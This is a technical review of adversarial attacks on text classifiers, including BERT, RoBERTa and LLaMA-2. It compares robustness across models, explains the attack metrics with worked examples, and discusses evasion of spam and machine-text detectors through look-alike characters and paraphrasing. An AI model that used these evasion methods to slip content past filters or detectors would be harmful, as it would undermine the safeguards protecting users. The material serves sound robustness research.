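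Flooding-X keeps the training error from falling below a set level. FreeLB adds small, harmful shifts to the word vectors during training. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100 percent for the correct label with a lower figure and spreads the rest over the other labels. Clean accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer any of the four methods, although label smoothing gets three times as many sentences right under TextFooler as the first of the four. Some of that advantage may not be real, because label smoothing makes a model less confident and TextFooler uses the model's probabilities to guide its search, so the attack may be searching less well. The same doubt applies to training at a high temperature, which raises accuracy under TextFooler to about 56 percent with almost the same clean accuracy.

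### Comparisons across architectures

All of these models are encoder transformers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compared BERT with the older WordCNN and WordLSTM on Rotten Tomatoes and AG News. The attacks were BAE, A2T and the paper's own GAversary, which keeps a population of altered texts and, over many rounds, combines the more promising ones and replaces words at random positions.

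BERT had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets and stayed ahead under all three attacks, but its lead varied a great deal. On AG News, it led WordCNN by 3.6 points before any attack, 0.6 points under A2T and 16.3 points under GAversary.

The two older designs, WordCNN and WordLSTM, have nearly the same accuracy on clean text. WordLSTM leads by one point on Rotten Tomatoes and by 0.06 points on AG News. On the same datasets, WordCNN leads by 5.7 and 4.7 points under the A2T attack, but WordLSTM leads by 1.2 and 5.2 points under GAversary. GAversary also changes more words than the other attacks and does not limit how much the meaning can change, so which model is more robust here depends on what the attacker is allowed to do as well as how the attack searches.

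Chiuseni and colleagues' study of smishing, or phishing by text message, covers a wider range of designs. It reports F1 because only 1.3 percent of its 27,037 English and Swahili messages are malicious. On unaltered messages, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.941, and a network combining convolutional and recurrent layers had 0.897. The researchers then replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, inserted invisible characters and misspelled words. The random forest kept a small lead at the lowest intensity of these changes, but at the highest its F1 fell to 0.044, while the network's fell to 0.460.

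The random forest uses weighted counts of words and short phrases, so a word with one foreign letter in it doesn't match any word in its training data. The network also processes whole words, but it uses the surrounding words too, so it can still get some information from those the attack didn't change. The forest's dependence on exact spelling does not hurt its accuracy on clean messages.

Multilingual BERT had almost the same clean F1 as the random forest, 0.943, and kept 0.800 under the strongest attack of this type. It splits unfamiliar words into fragments, some of which it may still recognise. This comparison is less fair than the one between the forest and the network, because the researchers tested the older models with general rewriting and the transformers with changes to selected tokens.

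Chiuseni and colleagues put more emphasis on a reversal between their two transformers. XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual encoder, scored higher than multilingual BERT on clean messages, at 0.957, but fell below it under attack, to 0.734. The test set has only about 71 malicious messages, so the clean gap amounts to a couple of errors and the gap under attack to a handful. The random forest's collapse is much better evidence for the paper's conclusion that clean performance does not predict robustness.

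### Larger models

Increasing the number of weights usually improves clean accuracy, but Wang and Lin's results for their largest model, BGE-M3, give little evidence that it also improves robustness. BGE-M3 has 567 million weights, about five times as many as BERT, and a clean accuracy of 93.36 percent on SST-2. TextFooler reduces its accuracy to 6.59 percent, the same as BERT's under that attack. Under TextBugger, BGE-M3 does better than BERT, with 38.00 percent accuracy compared with 28.08 percent.

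*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) is the most systematic study of model size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned generative models of many sizes as classifiers and attacked them by adding strings of tokens to the input. Larger models tended to be somewhat more robust on most tasks, but not reliably, and even the large ones were easy to fool without a defence. For the same amount of computing, training on adversarial examples improved robustness far more than increasing model size did.

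In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found the opposite tendency in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from 2023. They measured how much altering the texts lowered accuracy on three tasks. Accuracy dropped more for the model with 13 billion weights than for the one with 7 billion in five of six comparisons. On SST-2, the drops for the base models were 18.78 points with 13 billion weights and 0.14 with 7 billion. For the versions trained to chat, they were 41.55 and 22.11.

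The altered texts behind these figures came from a ready-made collection, AdvGLUE++, so nobody searched for each model's weak points separately. A model that is close to guessing also has little accuracy to lose, so the 7-billion-parameter base model's drop of 0.14 points could mean that it was robust or that it was poor at the task to begin with. The paper attributes the chat models' larger drops to their tendency to follow instructions, including an attacker's. That explanation fits poorly with a film review in which a few words have changed, since such a review contains no instructions.

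Training on an unrelated subject also changed how well the model withstood attack. After Asante and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, the accuracy it lost under attack on SST-2 rose from 0.14 to 34.54 points. Evidently, size alone does not determine how well a language model classifies text under attack.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Some researchers have argued that a classifier must give up accuracy on unaltered inputs to become robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where they constructed an artificial problem in which this trade-off is unavoidable.

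The label y is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 0.95. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sign of the average of all d matches it more than 99 percent of the time if η is at least 3/√d. In film reviews, a weak feature might be admiring reviewers' slight tendency to write "film" instead of "movie".

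Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 2η. The strong feature hardly moves, but the mean of each weak feature goes from ηy to −ηy, so together they point to the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy of 95 percent and keeps all of it. One that uses the weak features does better on clean data and fails under attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

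δ × p / (1 − p)

When the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time (p = 0.95), a classifier with 99 percent accuracy on clean data can have at most 19 percent accuracy under attack. This is because an attacked example whose strong feature is right looks just like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. To get above 95 percent on clean data, a classifier has to follow the weak features instead of the strong one in these cases.

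The proof holds for this problem and says nothing by itself about how closely film reviews resemble it. Yoo and Qi tested the question on text with a form of adversarial training, which means adding adversarial examples to the training data. Their method, also named A2T, first trains on the original texts for one pass. Before each of three further passes it attacks the current model until it has adversarial examples equal to 20 percent of the training set. It then looks for weights θ that minimise

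E[L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)]

Here L is the training error, A(θ, x, y) is the altered text that the attack produces, and α, which Yoo and Qi set to 1, is the weight given to altered texts. To make the attack cheap enough to run during training, A2T ranks words by gradient instead of by deletion. It finds substitutes in the same kind of word vectors as TextFooler, while a variant, A2T-MLM, takes them from a masked language model. These are the clean accuracies, averaged over three runs:

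| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 |
| BERT, Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 |
| BERT, SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 95.26 | 95.57 | 94.71 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 88.03 | 86.49 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.26 | 97.45 | 96.84 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.56 | 91.16 | 88.56 |

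A2T raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases. The gains are small, and those on Rotten Tomatoes could be chance because its test set has only about a thousand texts. The only losses are on SNLI, which poses the same kind of question as SciTail but has 550,000 training pairs, while the other sets have between 8,500 and 30,000 texts. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their image experiments, where adversarial training could help clean accuracy when examples were scarce and hurt it when they were plentiful. The extra texts act as additional training data, which helps a model most when it has little. Still, this is weak evidence, since it comes from one large dataset with losses of less than half a point.

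Training with A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by up to three points. Yoo and Qi think the substitute words cause this drop, because a word that fits a sentence may still change its meaning. For example, "brilliant" and "dull" both fit "a ___ film". Training on such substitutions teaches the classifier to keep a review's original label even when its meaning has been reversed. If they are right, much of the drop comes from bad training examples and would disappear with better ones.

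The A2T results do not refute the case for a trade-off, because the models gained so little robustness. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 66.0 percent on IMDB, but only from 91.6 to 90.6 on Rotten Tomatoes, and on Yelp it rose from 55.9 to 57.9. Wang and Lin's results for TAVAT, which trains on shifted word vectors, are similar. On SST-2, TAVAT raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler for all three encoders, yet none of them classified more than about 11 percent of the sentences correctly under attack. Small gains in robustness evidently need not reduce clean accuracy, but large ones still might, and the artificial problem concerns classifiers that withstand every allowed change.

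A defence that discards information may lower accuracy on unaltered text if it discards too much. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) removed the direction along which each text's token vectors vary most. They report better robustness on most of eight datasets, with clean accuracy comparable to that of other methods. When they removed several directions, clean accuracy fell sharply. Presumably the further directions carried information that the classifier needed for ordinary text, much like the weak features in the artificial problem.

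### What does predict robustness

The task and its data make a large difference. Wang and Lin's undefended RoBERTa has practically the same clean accuracy on SST-2 and SciTail, 93.79 and 93.60 percent. Under TextFooler its accuracy is 7.80 percent on SST-2 and 42.80 percent on SciTail. (TextBugger, on the other hand, brings it down to between 31 and 32 percent on both.)

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tried to predict attack success from the training data, before training or attacking the classifier. They drew many small training sets from nine public collections and described each set by 13 numbers. These cover the length and vocabulary of the texts, the number and balance of the labels, how the texts cluster when a sentence encoder turns them into vectors, and the error rate of a small convolutional network trained on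 the same data. For each set they also fine-tuned a transformer, attacked it in four ways and averaged the success rates. They then trained a random forest to predict that average from the 13 numbers.

When the training sets came from collections used to train the forest, its predictions were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa. For other collections, the average error was about 4.5 points for both. In one timing test, a prediction took 153 seconds, while training and attacking the model took 4,808.

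The forest could achieve its lower errors on familiar collections simply by recognising the collection, since two samples of AG News have nearly the same 13 numbers and nearly the same attack success rate. Unseen collections are a harder test, but perhaps not by as much as expected, because the nine collections include two versions of Amazon reviews and two of Yelp reviews. If one version was in the training group and the other in the test group, the forest had already seen very similar data.

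Robustness tended to be higher when the training data had a larger vocabulary and lower when it had more labels. Class separation was also among the most informative properties, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it goes with robustness or vulnerability. In the text, robustness is associated with a high value of an index that normally indicates well-separated classes, while a figure caption links separated clusters to vulnerability. The feature closest to clean accuracy is the small network's error rate. Dang and colleagues do not list it among the most influential features, and they report in their error analysis that it was one of the three features that contributed most to wrong forecasts.

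The forecast uses only the data, so it cannot distinguish between the four DeBERTa models with identical clean accuracy, which were all fine-tuned on the same sentences. The training method and results under other attacks are more informative for telling these models apart. A2T training reduced the success rate of the attack it used from 42.9 to 12.7 percent for BERT on IMDB. It also reduced the success rates of four attacks not used in training by 14 to 27 points.

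Old adversarial examples are a much poorer test of a model's robustness than a new attack. Yoo and Qi took 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT and gave them to the BERT trained with A2T. It labelled 93.96 percent of them correctly, which is nearly its accuracy on unaltered reviews. But when TextFooler searched for new changes that would fool this model, 66.0 percent of its attacks succeeded.

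## Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Researchers usually report the outcome of an attack in one of two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Both are calculated from the same counts, but they can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Papers also use different denominators.

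### A worked example

The TextAttack documentation includes a small experiment with all the counts needed to calculate accuracy under attack and attack success rate. It uses DeepWordBug, which misspells words, to attack a recurrent network trained on Rotten Tomatoes. The network mislabels 43 of 200 review sentences before the attack, so TextAttack skips those and attacks the other 157.

| | Texts | Share of all 200 | Share of the 157 attacked |
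|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 43 | 21.5% | |
| Right at first | 157 | 78.5% | 100% |
| Right at first, then flipped | 128 | 64.0% | 81.5% |
| Right at first and still right | 29 | 14.5% | 18.5% |

The network's clean accuracy is 78.5 percent, the attack success rate is 81.5 percent and the accuracy under attack is 14.5 percent. (The documentation later mentions "157 successful attacks", but 157 is the number of attempts. This makes it unclear which texts its averages cover: 15.5 percent of words changed and 32.7 queries per text.)

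If N is the number of test texts, C the number classified correctly at first and F the number that the attack flips, then

clean accuracy = C / N

attack success rate = F / C

accuracy under attack = (C − F) / N

Writing the last fraction as (C / N) × (C − F) / C gives the relation between the three:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the network above, the formula gives 0.785 × 0.185 = 0.145. A reader can use it to calculate a number that a paper omits or check the ones it includes. Wang and Lin report that BGE-M3 has a clean accuracy of 93.36 percent on SST-2 and that TextFooler has a success rate of 92.94 percent against it. Multiplying 93.36 by 1 − 0.9294 gives 6.59, which matches their published accuracy under attack.

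Wang and Lin also report a performance drop rate, which is the fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. In TextAttack's example, accuracy falls by 64.0 points from 78.5, a relative drop of 81.5 percent. It equals the success rate, and has to, because

1 − accuracy under attack / clean accuracy = 1 − (C − F) / C = F / C

A table that lists both therefore gives the same information twice. Wang and Lin average the drop over two attacks. For undefended BGE-M3 on SST-2, their average of 76.11 percent is the mean of the success rates of TextFooler (92.94 percent) and TextBugger (59.29 percent), which are too far apart for the mean to describe either attack well.

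The relative drop in accuracy equals the attack success rate only if the attack leaves wrongly classified texts alone. Some studies instead make the same kind of change to every test text, which can accidentally correct a wrong answer. These corrections reduce the drop in accuracy but not the number of successful attacks, so the relative drop is smaller than the success rate.

### Other definitions of the same terms

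In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) define the attack success rate over all test examples, but in their experiments they divide by only the correctly classified examples, to keep clean accuracy from confounding the result. On TextAttack's data, the first definition gives 64.0 percent and the second gives 81.5 percent. If texts misclassified before the attack also count as fooled, the first gives 85.5 percent.

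If the success rate counts only flipped answers but divides by all texts, it cannot exceed the classifier's clean accuracy, because an attack can only flip answers that were correct. Against a classifier with a clean accuracy of 50 percent, even an attack that never fails has a success rate of 50 percent. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) defines the attack success rate as the original accuracy minus the accuracy after the attack, so the same limit applies. Saxena reports rates above 50 percent for all the main models tested. For a BERT model that starts at 85.8 percent accuracy, a fall of 50 points means that the attack flipped 58 percent of the correct answers.

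*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the attack success rate from 100 and calls the result adversarial accuracy. For TextAttack's network this gives 18.5 percent, while accuracy under attack is 14.5 percent. The two are equal only if the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered text, and the gap widens as clean accuracy falls.

| Definition | Result on TextAttack's data |
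|---|---|
| Flipped texts / correctly classified texts | 81.5% |
| Flipped texts / all texts | 64.0% |
| Clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack | 64.0 points |
| 100 minus the success rate ("adversarial accuracy") | 18.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 14.5% |

A paper's results may also not match its own definition. In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) changed one word in each review and had ChatGPT label the result. They divide the number of successes by all test texts and describe the success rate as the difference in accuracy before and after the change. For typos in film review sentences, the success rate is 19.35 percent and accuracy drops by almost the same amount, 19.36 points. For look-alike letters, the success rate is 12.90 percent but accuracy drops by only 6.46 points, which could mean that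 some answers went from wrong to right.

For synonyms, the same paper reports a success rate of 52.00 percent and a drop in accuracy of 41.94 points. Dividing that drop by the clean accuracy of 80.65 percent gives 52.00 percent, so this success rate seems to count only texts that were classified correctly before the attack. The film review figures may come from a few dozen sentences rather than the stated 1,101, because all the accuracies are whole multiples of 1/31, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 would give the 61.29 percent reported after typos.

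Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, use "accuracy" to mean the average of the classifier's prediction scores, which are probabilities, instead of the share of texts it classifies correctly. They report this average before and after attacking 1,000 texts from each of two Arabic datasets. They argue that an attacker without access to the model would not know its true accuracy. But the person evaluating the attack needs only the test labels to calculate it.

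The substitution makes a large difference in their results on hotel reviews. WordCNN labels 75 percent of its test reviews correctly, but its "accuracy" before the attack is 32.09 percent. This is possible because a classifier with four labels can choose the right one after giving it a probability of only 0.32, as long as each of the others gets less. The attack succeeds on 50 percent of the reviews, but the mean score falls only from 32.09 to 32.05 percent. For BERT, the attack succeeds on 51 percent of the reviews, and the mean score falls from 88.59 to 73.90 percent.

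Alshahrani and colleagues conclude that BERT is more susceptible to the attack than the older designs, but the success rates don't support this. The rates are practically equal on the hotel reviews. On the other dataset, of social media posts, the attack succeeds 30 percent of the time against WordCNN and 26 percent against BERT. BERT's scores fell further, but they also started much higher.

### How the two measures can disagree

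Suppose classifier A has a clean accuracy of 95 percent and an accuracy under attack of 38 percent, while classifier B has 80 percent and 36 percent. In every hundred texts, the attack flips 57 of A's 95 correct answers, a success rate of 60 percent, and 44 of B's 80, a success rate of 55 percent. A has the higher accuracy under attack, but B has the lower attack success rate.

This happens whenever A's advantage over B is proportionally smaller under attack than on clean text. Here the ratio is 38/36, or 1.06, under attack and 95/80, or 1.19, on clean text. A classifies more clean texts correctly than B, but many of these extra correct answers become wrong under attack. Each one that does raises the attack success rate against A without reducing A's lead in accuracy under attack, because B got that text wrong even without the attack.

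The two measures disagree slightly in Wang and Lin's results for BGE-M3 on SciTail under TextFooler. The model trained with TAVAT has a higher accuracy under attack than the one trained with FreeLB (50.80 percent against 50.66) but also a higher attack success rate (46.59 percent against 46.55). These differences are well within sampling error. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that test common sense, RoBERTa trained with PGD has a lower accuracy under attack than undefended RoBERTa (48.01 percent against 48.24) but also a lower attack success rate (18.77 percent against 19.43). PGD training is therefore slightly harmful by the first measure and slightly helpful by the second, although these differences are also too small to matter.

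Gupta and colleagues' results contain a much larger reversal. They tested defences for BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SampleShielder classifies several random samples of the text and combines the answers. ATINTER, their own method, has a language model rewrite each text before classification to undo an attacker's changes. In the table, accuracy under attack is clean accuracy multiplied by their adversarial accuracy. This assumes that their success rate covers only correctly classified texts. All figures are percentages.

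| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler: 100 − success rate | TextFooler: accuracy under attack | BAE: 100 − success rate | BAE: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| SampleShielder | 41.4 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 41.7 | 17.3 |
| ATINTER | 83.0 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 16.9 |

SampleShielder has the highest adversarial accuracy of the defences under both attacks. Under BAE, its score is more than twice that of the undefended classifier and slightly above its own clean accuracy. But it labels only 41.4 percent of the original pairs correctly, while guessing would get about 33 percent right. Under BAE, all three versions get between 16 and 17.5 percent of the pairs right, and 1,000 pairs are too few to tell them apart. Under TextFooler, ATINTER gets nearly twice as many right as SampleShielder. Gupta and colleagues point out that SampleShielder's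 clean accuracy is close to random, and they judge ATINTER the better balance.

Removing parts of a text as a defence makes the classifier less sensitive to any single word, including the ones an attacker changes. But when the relation between two sentences depends on one "not", removing that word also removes information the classifier needs. The attack success rate reflects the lower sensitivity but excludes texts that the classifier gets wrong because of the defence.

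### Choosing between them

For someone who runs a classifier, accuracy under attack is usually more useful than attack success rate, because a wrong label does the same harm whether or not an attack caused it. It is also closer to what a real attacker cares about. A spammer wants messages to get past the filter, and some will do so without being altered because the filter already misclassifies them.

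Accuracy under attack assumes that someone attacks every text, however. If attackers alter only a share q of them, picked without regard to how the classifier handles them, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − q × attack success rate)

If a tenth of the texts were attacked, classifier A from the invented example would be right 89.3 percent of the time and B 75.6 percent. A is more accurate than B at every value of q, even though the attack success rate is higher against A.

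The formula also shows when a defence that lowers clean accuracy is worth using. On SST-2, ATINTER reduces BERT's clean accuracy from 92.4 to 92.0 percent but raises its accuracy under TextFooler from 4.4 to 22.1 percent, converted in the same way as above. The defended classifier is therefore more accurate overall when attackers alter more than about 2 percent of the texts. This threshold would be different for another attack method.

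The success rate is better suited to comparing attacks. Against a single classifier, both measures rank attacks the same way, because clean accuracy doesn't change. When the attacks were run on different classifiers, the success rate removes the effect of how many texts each classifier got right before the attack. That alone doesn't make the comparison fair, because the correctly classified texts may be easier to flip on one classifier than on another.

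Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can both mislead when reported without clean accuracy. On SST-2, a program that gives every text the same label beats undefended BERT on both measures. Reporting clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack makes such a program easy to spot, and the success rate can be calculated from those two figures. Accuracy under attack and success rate also depend on how hard the attack searched, and both count a changed label as a successful attack even if the new label is correct for the altered text.

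### Sampling error under attack

Attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on only a few hundred texts. The standard error formula for clean accuracy also applies to accuracy under attack. If a classifier still labels 29 of 200 texts correctly under attack, its accuracy is 14.5 percent, with a standard error of √(0.145 × 0.855 / 200), or 2.5 points. The 95 percent interval extends 4.9 points either way, from about 9.6 to 19.4 percent. With 1,000 texts, the margin would be 2.2 points.

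The attack success rate has a smaller denominator than accuracy under attack and so, in this example, a wider margin of error. The margin is 6.1 points for 128 flips in 157 attempts. Low clean accuracy shrinks the denominator further. SampleShielder's success rates on MNLI come from only about 414 of the 1,000 pairs that Gupta and colleagues sampled.

If a second classifier still labeled 40 of 200 texts correctly after the attack, its accuracy under attack would be 20 percent, 5.5 points higher than the first one's. If the two were tested on separate samples, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference is about 7.4 points. When both are tested on the same 200 texts, McNemar's test applies as it does to clean accuracy, with a text counted as correct if the classifier still labels it correctly after the attack.

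These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. They are calculated for a fixed attack, so they do not include the chance that a better search would have flipped some of the 29.

### When the attacker alters only one class

In a film review test, the attack tries to make the classifier label positive reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. A real spammer alters only spam, and people who send ordinary mail have no reason to disguise it. If spam is a small share of the messages, accuracy can stay almost unchanged while the filter stops catching spam.

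Suppose a filter processes 10,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious. Its recall is 95 percent and its false positive rate 1 percent, so it catches 95 malicious messages and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. An attack on the malicious messages then reduces the number caught to 5 (the numbers are invented):

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages caught | 95 | 5 |
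| Legitimate messages flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 98.96% | 98.06% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Precision | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| F1 | 64.6% | 4.9% |

Accuracy falls by nine tenths of a point. The attack success rate, with the 95 detected messages as its denominator, is 90/95, or 94.7 percent. In general, the fall in accuracy is

share of malicious messages × recall × attack success rate

which is 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.947, or 0.009. Even a perfect attack could not lower accuracy by more than 0.95 points.

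Recall under attack is the figure to report for a filter like this. Applying the earlier relation to the malicious class alone gives recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − attack success rate). Precision and F1 also reflect the collapse, but unlike recall they change with the share of malicious messages.

### Why the threshold matters

A filter normally computes a score for each message and flags the message if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious messages and flags more legitimate ones. It also tends to make the filter look more robust, because an attacker has to push the score further down.

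Suppose the owner of the filter lowers its threshold until the false positive rate is 10 percent. The filter now catches 99 of the 100 malicious messages before the attack and 60 after it. The attack success rate has fallen from 94.7 to 39.4 percent, although the model gives each message the same score as before. The filter also flags 990 legitimate messages instead of 99. If the threshold were low enough to flag every message, the attack success rate would be zero.

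An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the detector's false positive rate. A fair comparison sets each detector's threshold on unaltered legitimate texts so that all of them have the same false positive rate, say 1 percent. It then keeps those thresholds fixed during the attack and reports recall before and after.

### Detectors of machine-generated text

Research on machine-text detection has this one-sided form. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) studies detectors that have to separate human from machine writing after training on very few examples. The attacker alters only machine-written passages, to pass them off as human. The paper's method, REACT, trains a detector against a language model that rewrites passages to sound human. REACT guides each rewrite with two sample texts from a growing collection, the most human-sounding and the most machine-like.

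REACT was compared with eight other detectors on four datasets, using training sets of 32 to 256 examples. Its average F1 on unaltered text was 93.72 percent, 4.95 points above the next best detector. Across four attacks, including paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, the average success rate against REACT was 10.04 percent, 3.66 points lower than against the best competing detector in each setting.

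An average over attacks understates the risk if an attacker can choose the strongest one, so Duan and colleagues also report the highest success rate among the four. REACT did best on this measure in 15 of 16 combinations of dataset and training size, by 8.20 points on average. Its advantage is larger against the strongest attack than when results are averaged over all four.

They leave detectors with a clean accuracy of 75 percent or less out of this comparison because the success rate is "not informative" near random guessing. Their results on unaltered text show that it can be uninformative for two opposite reasons. With 32 training examples on one dataset, the detector PECOLA has an accuracy of 50.24 percent and an F1 of 0.96 percent. It recognises almost no machine text, so any success rate would be based on the handful of passages it does detect. On another dataset, the detector CoCo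 has an accuracy of 53.17 percent but an F1 of 68.12 percent. If half the test texts are machine-written, as the scores suggest, CoCo catches practically all of them but also flags about 94 percent of the human ones. Rewritten machine text would rarely get past it, so it would look very robust.

The 75 percent cut-off removes such extreme cases, but two detectors above it can still differ in how readily they flag human writing. Duan and colleagues report recall at a 1 percent false positive rate in an appendix. They do not give false positive rates next to the attack success rates.

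A false positive rate on unaltered human text might not be enough to evaluate REACT, because its training data also includes rewritten human passages labeled as machine text. A detector trained this way could learn to flag anything that has been through a paraphrasing tool, even if a person wrote the original. That would lower the success rate of paraphrasing attacks, but it might cause more false alarms for people who use such tools to polish their own writing. Paraphrasing the human test texts as well and counting how many the detector flags would show whether this happens.

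### Several labels per text

The success rate has a similar limitation when a text can have more than one label. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) classify medical articles by the kind of study they describe, such as a randomised trial or a case report, using 61 possible labels. To test robustness, they replaced every drug, disease or other topical term their software identified with another of the same type, and randomly deleted, inserted and swapped words. The right labels should stay the same, because a trial of a heart drug is still a trial if the text names a different drug.

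Ming and colleagues use attack terms, although these changes are not attacks in the usual sense because no step searches for the version that a particular classifier gets wrong. Their "robust accuracy" is the F1 score on the altered articles, not an accuracy, and it doesn't cover every allowed change. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly assigned labels that the classifier no longer assigns after the changes.

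They compared an existing classifier with several retrained versions. The most robust one learned from training texts in which half the articles had their topical terms replaced by general markers such as "disorder", along with a training penalty that discouraged it from encoding an article's topic. The scores pool all labels over 33,205 test articles:

| | Existing classifier | Retrained classifier |
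|---|---|---|
| F1, original articles | 0.668 | 0.671 |
| F1, altered articles | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Recall, original articles | 0.658 | 0.691 |
| Recall, altered articles | 0.513 | 0.575 |
| Precision, original articles | 0.677 | 0.652 |
| Precision, altered articles | 0.649 | 0.637 |
| Attack success rate | 25.41% | 19.94% |

The existing classifier's recall falls by 22.0 percent of its original value, less than the attack success rate of 25.41 percent. The fall is smaller because the attack changes every text without a search. The classifier loses 16.7 points of recall on labels it had assigned correctly but gains 2.2 points from labels it had missed in the original articles.

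The success rate does not count labels wrongly added after the changes, so an attack on a classifier that gave every article all 61 labels would have a success rate of zero. Based on the recall and precision figures, the retrained classifier assigns about 9 percent more labels to the original articles than the existing one does, and a classifier that assigns more labels is likely to keep more of its correct ones when the text changes.

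This accounts for at most part of the improvement. Ming and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, so a classifier can't raise it just by assigning labels more freely. On the altered articles it is 0.664 for the retrained classifier and 0.637 for the existing one, while on the original articles the scores are close, at 0.741 and 0.736. The retrained classifier is therefore more robust to these changes even by a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

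## Whether a successful attack leaves the correct label unchanged

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate both score a classifier's answer to an altered text against the original text's label. If the alteration changes the text's meaning so that a different label is correct, a classifier that gives the new label can count as fooled.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe a TextFooler attack on BERT that appears to change the correct label. The original sentence, from Rotten Tomatoes, praises a film team who "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and BERT labels it positive. In TextFooler's version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labels this negative, as most readers presumably would, yet the attack counts as a success and lowers BERT's accuracy under attack.

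An adversarial example is valid only if people would still give the altered text its original label. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, made this a requirement and noted that few of the attacks it covered took it into account. Most attacks use an automatic similarity score instead of human judgement. In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin likewise describe a change as acceptable if a proxy measure of its distance from the original stays below a threshold.

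### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the rules an attack may have to follow into four kinds. They illustrate each kind with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks the rule.

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still says the same thing | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
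| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

Not every attack aims to satisfy all four constraints. Misspelling attacks allow errors that a grammar checker would catch, and paraphrasing attacks may replace most of the characters. Synonym attacks such as TextFooler are supposed to satisfy all four, so Morris and colleagues tested whether they do.

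### TextFooler under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues showed paid online workers the original and altered texts side by side. Ten workers rated each pair on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, an older synonym attack, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues wanted at least 4 ("agree").

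Workers asked to rate how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs. Earlier studies often asked about similarity, which may be why their results looked better.

TextFooler also did poorly on the other constraints. For half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. When workers saw a mixture of original and altered film review sentences, they told them apart 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

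Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They asked people whether swapping one word for another would preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute at 0.9. They give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7. For whole sentences, they tried similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, at which judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This threshold is not comparable to TextFooler's sentence threshold because the two use different sentence encoders. They also used a grammar checker to reject any substitution that introduced an error.

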